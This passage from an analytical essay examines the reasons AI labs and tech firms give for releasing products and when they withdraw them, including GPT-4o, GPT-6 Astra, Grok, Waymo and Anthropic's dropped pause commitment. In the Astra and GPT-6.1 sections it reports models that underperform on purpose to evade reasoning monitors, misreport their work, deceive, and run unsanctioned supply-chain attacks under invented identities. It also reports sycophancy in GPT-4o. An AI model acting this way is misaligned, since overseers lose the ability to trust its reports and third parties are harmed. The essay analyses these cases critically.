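Encryption is the strongest evidence here against a general rule that public promises make products hard to withdraw. Zuckerberg had announced a vision for the whole company, a grander statement than anything he said about filters, yet Meta faced little more than some criticism for abandoning it on Instagram. Meta also never made the promise its yardstick. It counted the people who had opted in to encryption, and by that measure the feature looked dispensable. If Meta had judged its teams by the share of private messages they encrypted, low use would have counted as a failure,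 and Meta would probably have fixed it by turning encryption on for everyone.

A stated reason therefore seems to make a feature harder to change when the company turns that reason into a target and measures its staff's work against it. But companies are most likely to set such targets for things that make money, as Facebook did with comments and reshares. Showing that the target has an effect apart from profit would require a case where a company kept protecting a score after it stopped being good for business, and none of these three cases fits that description.

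## The reasons AI labs give for releasing frontier models

AI labs have given at least six reasons for releasing frontier models, often several at once, whereas Facebook gave one main reason for reordering its News Feed. Some of the labs' reasons would still hold after a withdrawal or even be reasons for one, while others make almost any withdrawal look like a mistake.

### Learning by gradual exposure

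OpenAI releases a series of steadily stronger models instead of waiting until it has a very powerful one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition gives the public, institutions and policymakers time to understand the technology, adapt to it and regulate it, and lets OpenAI learn from how people use each model.

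This assumes that each release does limited harm, that people notice the harm, and that someone acts on it before the next release. The last assumption looks doubtful given how quickly models came out in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. At that rate, nearly five new models would come out while a government spent a year writing a rule.

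Iterative deployment makes withdrawal easy to justify, because a lab that releases a model in order to learn can withdraw it if it learns something bad, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update. Altman wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between benefits and harms shifted, but he did not say how anyone would recognise the shift. Without a test for that, no finding could defeat the argument for iterative deployment, because a lab can treat every harm it discovers as a lesson learned and therefore as a sign that the method works.

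### A careful lab at the frontier

Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that many of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that researchers could hardly make progress on them without access to such systems. If so, people who worry about AI need to work on frontier models.

But a lab can study a model without selling it. Anthropic wrote in the same essay that it had trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research before any public release. To justify release, a lab must also argue that sales pay for the next model, or that a leading product gives it more influence over rivals and governments. The argument also depends on the lab staying more careful than the competitors it hopes to influence. Evidence that the lab's releases speed up the race more than its research protects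 people would defeat the argument, but nobody has a good way to measure either effect.

By 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings show how hard it is to tell when risk outweighs the argument for release. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. On 9 November it launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic had not treated the model as crossing a threshold for autonomy, although METR, an independent evaluator, had just estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9. The day after the launch, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. It based that judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had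 observed in current ones, and it kept selling both versions.

This is probably the hardest of the six reasons to reconcile with a long withdrawal, because it treats lost business as a loss for safety too. Suppose withdrawing a model would avoid 100 units of harm and cost the lab the equivalent of 80 units in lost business, with no reversal cost. The lab should withdraw it. But if its executives also believe that losing ground to careless rivals would do 30 units of harm, they will count 110 units against withdrawal and keep the model on sale. They could believe this without ever having said so, which means the extra 30 is not a reversal cost. A withdrawal of a few days would hardly threaten the lab's position, so the argument gives no reason to resist one.

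### Weights that anyone can copy

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued for open weights in an open letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Zuckerberg argued that publishing them would give more people the benefits of AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also thought publishing them would be safer, partly because outsiders could examine the models and partly because large institutions with a lot of computing power could hold small groups of wrongdoers in check. He said Meta could afford to do this because selling access to models was not its business.

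The safety premise fails if a model lets a small group do damage that larger institutions can't prevent. Discovering this after the weights are released is of little use for that model, because people keep copies. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people went on sharing them. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey a request to delete it, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can publish the model again.

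Withdrawing open weights therefore avoids very little harm (H in the rule H > V + R), so even a lab with no reversal cost has almost nothing to gain from it. The lab can still change its policy for the next model. Zuckerberg did so in July 2025, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had told an interviewer in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed in a way that made it irresponsible, so the change need not have embarrassed him much. Competition and the growing cost of models could also explain Meta's new caution.

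### Defenders before attackers

A model that finds security flaws can help people fix them or exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners, including Apple and NVIDIA, to help them protect their software against AI attacks, as Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* reports. OpenAI later limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In November it introduced a model for security teams, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes within limits that researchers set.

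The head start helps only if defenders repair flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the test results and risks of Mythos Preview, the first version, is dated 7 April. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. If Mythos found 1,000 serious flaws and defenders fixed 60 a week, 460 would still be open after nine weeks. A trusted user who leaked or misused the model would also undermine the argument.

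A lab can easily withdraw a model from a short list of known organisations. But the argument for releasing it to defenders also gives the lab a reason to keep it available, because if attackers already have something similar, withdrawal would hurt defenders most. If attackers have nothing similar, defenders can manage without the model for a while at less risk.

The argument also no longer applies once the public gets the model, so general release needs its own reason. Anthropic's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gave safeguards as that reason. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable passes some risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this had made Fable "safe for general use". It tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. It said they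 intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Starting with tight restrictions and loosening them later is sensible, because a lab that discovers a problem along the way can stop loosening them.

### When rivals offer the same capability

Anthropic's *Core Views* also explained that the company began selling Claude, after first holding it back, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A related provision in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for judging dangerous capabilities, lets the company adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

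The argument that withdrawing a model makes little difference because rivals sell similar ones can be correct for each lab, yet leave everyone worse off when all the labs act on it. Suppose five labs sell models that are equally useful to criminals, who do 100 units of harm with them and can switch between them freely. If one lab withdraws its model, the criminals move to the other four and the harm stays close to 100. If all five withdraw, the harm falls to zero. A lab that relies on this argument should therefore reconsider it whenever a rival withdraws, since the last lab still selling such a model could prevent all 100 units of harm by stopping.

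The argument that a model adds nothing to what criminals could get elsewhere would fail if the model were found to help them more than its competitors do. Labs tend to make claims of this kind in their own advertising. Anthropic announced in June that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. That claim is hard to reconcile with the argument, although restricting Mythos to selected users partly addresses the problem.

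The benchmark scores on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page give the argument mixed support. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% to Fable's 51.4% in a test of business workflows, and Fable led 69.9% to 61.2% in a test of software engineering, so customers have real alternatives for ordinary work. The page has no Gemini scores for hacking or protein design, where a comparison would matter most for safety. It lists hacking scores of 61% for GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2, but each lab used different tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of which model would help an attacker more.

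### Lives lost through delay

The sixth reason is that slowing AI down would cause deaths, which the investor Marc Andreessen called "a form of murder" in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Labs usually make the argument more gently. Anthropic said in June that its models were helping to speed up the development of new treatments, but it did not estimate how many people would die if it withdrew the models.

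Driverless cars are a better test of this argument than AI models, because people can compare them with human drivers. In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, complained that reporters covered crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, far more than the 1.2 million deaths a year in ordinary crashes. He told them that if a negative article put someone off autonomous vehicles, "you're killing people".

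Musk's argument depended on Autopilot being safer than the driving it replaced. The 1.2 million deaths were a measure of the harm a safer car could prevent, but they weren't evidence that Tesla had built one. Despite Musk's argument, Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars in the United States after a two-year investigation by the road safety regulator, though it disputed the regulator's analysis. The recall was a software update that added more warnings for inattentive drivers, so Tesla kept Autopilot and could still defend it with the same argument.

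Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, made a similar case in July 2023 with full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers". On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise kept its driverless cars running until California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits on 24 October. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

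Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting reports that their car had caused the accident. They did not make sure regulators understood that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They seem to have been defending a position they had taken in public, much as participants in Tetlock's experiment did. Cruise also had ordinary commercial motives, since it had won permission to expand its paid service in San Francisco only two months earlier and was competing with Waymo. One terrible crash could not refute a claim about average safety, but Cruise lost its permits over that crash and what it had told the regulator.

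Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had much better evidence when it faced a similar decision in November 2026. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). There is less evidence on deaths because they are rare. At the 2023 US average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about 3.4 deaths over that distance.

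On 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept providing more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

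Waymo limited its pause to freeways, which dealt with the flaw while preserving most of the benefit. It could have argued that even this pause would put passengers back in more dangerous cars. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes on a set of trips and Waymo would have 18. If a tenth of each total happened on freeways, and every freeway passenger switched to a human driver, the pause would lead to about eight more injury crashes. That harm matters, but Waymo's good average did not show that its cars could handle a closed freeway.

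The comparison gives only weak evidence about the effect of stated reasons. California acted first in both cases, so each company chose only whether to stop in other states too, and both quickly did. Waymo had less to lose than Cruise because its city service continued. At most, the two cases suggest that a company can believe delay leads to deaths and still stop, particularly when it can stop only the dangerous part of its service.

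Labs can do something similar. If a model helps researchers develop medicines but also helps criminals, the lab can withdraw it from the public and keep it available to approved researchers. Patients who would benefit from those medicines then lose little or nothing. Anthropic already runs such a programme for life scientists. The argument that people will die because of delay supports continued access for these researchers much more clearly than for everyone else.

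### Launch documents from late 2026

The six reasons come mostly from essays, open letters and policies. Labs write launch announcements for customers, and a few from autumn 2026 are quite different from those documents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with difficult technical work, including two solved problems in the physics of black holes, and a lower price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises "a new standard for professional work", also at lower cost. The table compares these launches with that of GPT-6 Astra in September. Its last column records any withdrawal condition, meaning a finding, named in advance, that would lead the developer to restrict or remove the product.

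| Launch | Reason given | Evidence offered | Withdrawal condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Hard technical work at a lower price, with safeguards that make general access possible | Benchmarks, customers' experience, and tests for biological, cyber and other risks | None on Fable's product page |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | Better professional work at lower cost | Benchmarks, tests of dangerous abilities, and tests of behaviour that include worse results than before | None among the system card's seven safety highlights |
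| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | More intelligence, and behaviour that users can trust with more tasks | Benchmarks and a test of whether the model exceeds its instructions | None attached to the Critical cyber threshold, which calls for stronger safeguards |

These few documents come from two companies and don't cover how other labs explain their releases. Gemini 4 appears in them only as a competitor in Anthropic's benchmarks.

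If the findings of Kreps and colleagues carry over to AI labs, abandoning these reasons should do fairly little damage to a lab's reputation, because "this model does better work for less money" is a very practical reason. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.2 Astra over a security flaw, customers might be furious at losing it, but few would call the company a hypocrite.

Anthropic's reason for general access goes further and comes close to stating a condition for withdrawal. Anthropic wrote that Fable's safeguards against misuse are what "allows us to make it available to all users". On the product page, Anthropic acknowledged that without them people could misuse the model for "wide-reaching cyberattacks" or to build biological weapons. By that logic, if the safeguards stopped working, the reason for selling Fable to everyone would disappear, and Anthropic could cite its own statement to justify withdrawing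 it. The company did not say how badly the safeguards would have to fail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards), but its summary does not explain what would happen if someone found one.

Both labs name thresholds in advance, but mainly to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already slowed the release for more testing, as Axios reported. After confirming the danger, it strengthened the safeguards and released the model. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and was the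 first model OpenAI released at the High level for AI self-improvement.

Anthropic's next biology threshold, CB-2, covers models that could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of it but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have crossed it. He quotes an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model, but no report from it scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A vague threshold makes it easier for each new model to improve modestly on the last without any single result forcing a decision.

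Labs are more candid in their system cards than in their announcements. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents, and released the model anyway. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's admissions that its November model more often left known obstacles out of reports on its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such admissions may make later withdrawal easier, because a lab that has already described a weakness does not contradict itself by acting on it. Similarly, an agency that had admitted the limits of its insulin pump trial would have less to explain later.

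OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned", which left little room for doubt. As evidence, OpenAI cited a test of whether the model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, since a model that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 independent trials in a row about 5% of the time. Six days after the launch, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Anyone who read only the announcement would have had a stronger impression of what OpenAI knew.

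Findings made before a launch can change a model quickly. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), outside testers got access to the model on 26 October. With separate biological filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and on 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, including one that refused every such request. All the variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup safeguard, and OpenAI could fix it without cancelling anything. OpenAI also had no customers using the model yet and had not told the public why they should have it.

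## What happened when AI labs withdrew, restored or cancelled models

In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o within three days of announcing it, even though customers were already using it and the company had publicly given a reason for releasing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the update on 25 April and said it improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised even dangerous plans, such as stopping their medication. Altman agreed on 27 April that it had become too sycophantic, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

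OpenAI explained in May that some of its testers had thought the model seemed slightly off before the launch. The company went ahead because the update had done well in trials with users, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Withdrawing the update therefore meant giving up something many people had liked at first. But users kept GPT-4o itself, so V, the value lost, was small. Altman's stated reason for the update also favoured withdrawal, since he had promised a better personality and users were telling him they had got a worse one.

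### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

Removing GPT-4o altogether proved much harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and moved ChatGPT's users to it without warning. No new safety finding prompted the switch, although OpenAI said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the reaction on Reddit, where some people complained of broken work routines and others grieved as if they had lost a friend. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" and credited GPT-4o with helping them through depression. Within three days of the launch, Altman had said the model would return, and he called its sudden removal a mistake.

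OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying customers. Altman said the company would watch how many of them used it when deciding when to retire it, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. He also promised plenty of notice. The plan to watch usage was close to a withdrawal condition, except that it depended on demand instead of harm and he never said how low usage would have to fall.

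On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fifteen days was much less than the several months of notice that Platformer had recommended in August, and arguably less than the "plenty" of notice OpenAI had promised. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. When Altman appeared on a live podcast, the host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were coming in. Some people began building their own versions through the interface for software developers, where the model remained available.

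The 0.1% figure understates the remaining demand for GPT-4o because it is a share of all users, including those on free accounts, who had not been able to choose the model since August. If 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that the 0.1% represented about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Instagram's figure for encrypted messages had a similar flaw. However, 2% would still be a small minority, and OpenAI had said in advance that it would judge by usage.

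The company, the model and the original launch justification were the same in both removals, so that justification can't explain why OpenAI reversed the first removal, in August, but not the second, in February. If public promises bind companies strongly, the second removal should have been harder, because by then Altman had also promised to keep the model for paying customers. But that promise was conditional, and most of the customers it covered had moved to other models. Users also had some warning the second time and could choose a friendlier tone in the newer models.

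Lawsuits may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o. By early 2026 several plaintiffs were blaming the model for delusions and suicides, and every extra month on sale could have added to the claims. OpenAI's announcement talked about usage and did not mention safety, but a company facing such lawsuits has a good legal reason to avoid the subject. OpenAI may therefore have retired the model partly for safety reasons and presented this as routine, although it left the model available to developers, which is evidence against that interpretation.

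### What the keep4o campaign wanted to keep

The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, were attached to the product. That doesn't show whether they also cared about OpenAI's reason for launching it, and only anger at OpenAI for contradicting that reason would count towards R, the reversal cost.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign. Lai traced the resistance to users' reliance on GPT-4o for work and their attachment to it as a companion, neither of which depends on anything OpenAI said at launch. Lai also found that being denied a choice was a major trigger, which turned private disappointment into a collective protest about users' rights. The posts came from people who chose to complain in public, so they can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's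 hundreds of millions of users.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, Altman wrote that part of the company's mission was to put very capable AI tools in people's hands for free or at a great price. Replacing it with GPT-5, which free users also got, fit that aim better than bringing GPT-4o back only for subscribers. If the protesters had been defending OpenAI's stated reason, the paywall should have annoyed them more than the replacement did. But most of them wanted the model back, and many were willing to pay for it.

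The launch may still have helped create the attachment. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o as a warm, talkative voice assistant, and on the same day Altman posted "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with an AI. People who hear a product described that way may be more likely to treat it as a companion. If so, what OpenAI said in 2024 made the model harder to remove in 2025 by raising V, not R. Lai's posts don show how much of the attachment came from the launch and how much from the model's own manner, which people would probably have grown attached to without any advertising.

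Lai's finding about choice shows that part of the anger came from how OpenAI removed the model, which a company can change without keeping the product. Platformer advised giving notice, but made an exception for models that pose a risk of catastrophic harm. A company that withdrew such a model without notice would face the full August reaction, because it would have no time to soften it.

### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

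OpenAI committed to releasing GPT-6 Astra before it had finished checking whether the model was safe. In August 2026 it paused parts of the work because of the model's hacking abilities but said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later it began the release.

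OpenAI justified going ahead with Astra by arguing that better safeguards and better behaviour outweighed the new danger. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. In the same document, OpenAI admits that Astra was harder to monitor. When testers instructed it to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it could deliberately underperform without being caught.

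Executives gave the public a grander account. Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called Astra a "generational leap" and ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) Two days earlier, Altman had written about the need for caution while announcing that a launch was near, and had acknowledged "an obvious tension" between the two, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*.

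Competition is a less high-minded explanation. OpenAI told reporters that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes a company trying to regain the initiative. Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models that week. OpenAI could have had these commercial motives and also believed what it said about the safeguards.

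OpenAI imposed most of the restrictions on Astra at launch. It first gave access to a limited set of organisations, kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and ran monitors that could pause a customer's task if the model seemed to be exceeding its authority. OpenAI expected these checks to interrupt some legitimate work and planned to relax them as it learned more.

### Calls to reconsider Astra

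Senators began asking questions within a week. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman on 9 September that the new model was reportedly "even less auditable and more prone to deception". The next day another Democrat, Chris Van Hollen, demanded to know what risk standard OpenAI had used to approve the release. TMTPost's *美国参议员致信OpenAI* reports that he gave the company until 17 September to reply. He wrote that OpenAI should stop offering its models to the public if it couldn't show that they were safe enough to monitor.

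Van Hollen was attempting something like rhetorical entrapment. He contrasted OpenAI's description of Astra as one of its safest models with its admission that people could no longer follow the model's reasoning as well as before. OpenAI had published both statements, so it could not easily deny either.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, answered that week's inquiries by calling the Hugging Face attack an important warning and pointing to the company's detailed report on it, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). OpenAI had already said that Astra was not involved in that attack, so his answer did not defend Astra's release. On 29 September, Senator Van Hollen said he was still waiting for answers to key questions, in a post reproduced in *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns* (2026). Pointing out a contradiction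 puts little pressure on a company when the critic can't block the product.

Stronger evidence against Astra had arrived the day before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had run simulated hacking exercises to see whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra invented identities to submit the code and sometimes argued against security reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

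These results conflict with OpenAI's claim that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The two organisations used different tests, so the results don't refute the claim, but they show that it did not hold in every test. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, telling the model plainly that anything unlisted was off limits cut complete attacks from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

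The institute had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so customers faced less risk than these figures imply. Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behaviour concerning because the model attacked even targets it had described as real.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) states that the tests took place before the model's public release, but the institute published the results 25 days after it. If OpenAI saw the results before launch, it had already decided not to withhold the model because of them, and their publication gave it no new information.

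OpenAI kept Astra on sale. In September, after further incidents involving models in testing, it suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools. The suspension made its research safer but didn't change customers' access to Astra.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to handle harder tasks with less help, but in testing it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

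OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 and a damaging report on GPT-6 Astra became public on the same day. The two cases look almost like an experiment on how launch justifications affect withdrawal. OpenAI had spent September telling people why they should have Astra, but it had not yet made such a case for GPT-6.1.

Revenue explains just as well why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 but kept GPT-6 Astra. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-6 Astra was worth 80 units to OpenAI, that GPT-6.1 would have added another 10, and that stopping either would have avoided 40 units of harm. Even with no reversal cost, OpenAI would cancel GPT-6.1, because 40 is more than 10, and keep GPT-6 Astra, because 40 is less than 80. Customers had also begun to rely on GPT-6 Astra, while nobody outside the company could have relied on GPT-6.1.

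The evidence also differed. OpenAI's own staff had found GPT-6.1 worse than its predecessor, but their tests had shown GPT-6 Astra to be better than Sol on most measures. An executive who trusts in-house tests more than outside ones would have made both decisions without considering consistency.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had commercial downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came just before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He expected cynics to call the decision a publicity stunt, but thought this unlikely, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. But OpenAI still had new models to sell. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that it had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only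 the week before.

OpenAI also kept the underlying model and planned to build later versions on it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have, so what OpenAI called a cancellation affected it about as much as a delay. GPT-6.2 was more likely than before to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This sounds like one of the faults Jain had described, though it may have been much milder.

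The way OpenAI promoted GPT-6 Astra may even have made it easier to cancel the successor. OpenAI had advertised Astra as a model that stayed within bounds, and its research vice-president, Amelia Glaese, had told reporters that people need to trust models more as the models do more on their own. Releasing a less trustworthy version a month later would have contradicted that message. A company that justifies a launch by the model's good behaviour commits itself to that behaviour as well as to the product. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI made this argument, and Jain could have applied the same standard even if Glaese had never spoken.

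### Grok and the free speech defence

Elon Musk's company xAI resisted longer when people misused its chatbot, Grok, and it had a principle ready to justify this. In late December 2025, X, xAI's social network, made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok. Users soon asked it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs of real people. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

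On 9 January 2026 X limited the feature in public replies to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office said this insulted victims by turning unlawful image-making into a premium service. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. In the following days Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and California's attorney general began an inquiry. On 14 January X said it would stop Grok's account from putting real people into bikinis and similar clothing, even for subscribers, and would block users from creating such images wherever they were illegal. Reporters found that Grok's separate app could still make them.

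Musk cited free speech in the editing tool's defence after governments objected, but X had not launched the tool to protect free speech. The case is therefore only a loose test of the claim about launch justifications, as Instagram's surgery filters were. It does suggest that a broad principle obliges people to do very little. In 2022, while he was buying the network, Musk said that by free speech he meant "that which matches the law". A block that applied where the images were illegal fitted that definition, so he could give way to regulators without contradicting himself.

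The principle might explain the five days between the paywall and the wider restriction, and perhaps some of the two weeks before, but so might ordinary reluctance to remove a popular feature. The timing of the retreat suggests that regulators prompted it, since X announced it within days of the first national bans and the Ofcom investigation.

A government can force a much faster withdrawal. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. It restored them gradually after negotiations. Earlier that month Anthropic had told the public that Fable's safeguards made it safe for general use, but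 it could obey the order without changing its mind about that. The episode also shows that labs can take a hosted model offline within hours, so when they take weeks, the delay is not technical.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment, made in its 2023 safety policy, to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

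Anthropic gave other reasons: tests of dangerous abilities had been less conclusive than it had hoped, governments had done little to regulate AI, and some of the strictest security measures in the old policy might be impossible for one company to achieve. It replaced the commitment with a promise to publish regular reports on risk and a set of safety goals. It also said it would consider delaying development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

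The central argument is that the world is safer with a careful lab at the frontier, the same argument Anthropic had long used to justify releasing models at all. Here a launch justification seems to have worked against restraint. This didn't depend on embarrassment or fear of contradiction, because the company only had to apply its published reasoning to a new question. But a lab that held the same belief privately would have been just as reluctant to pause, and a lab that mainly wanted revenue would have found the argument convenient.

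Critics noticed at once, but the most visible protest came nine months later. On 18 November the signers of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the dropped commitment. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

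Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a good time for critics to speak, since investors had reason to listen. The statement could still affect the share price or recruitment. But the company had released several models and grown quickly between February and November, so any commercial cost was too small to change its course. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September over what he saw as irresponsible competition between the company and OpenAI. ABC News reports that his complaint was about the race as a whole, so he might have left even if Anthropic had kept its old policy.

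In the same week that it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic kept another promise of restraint despite serious and immediate consequences. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In September the Defense Department reaffirmed its ban on Mythos, according to Semafor.

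### Promises of benefit and promises of restraint

The record only partly supports the simplest form of the claim about launch justifications, which predicts that promises to give people something will hold more firmly than promises to hold back.

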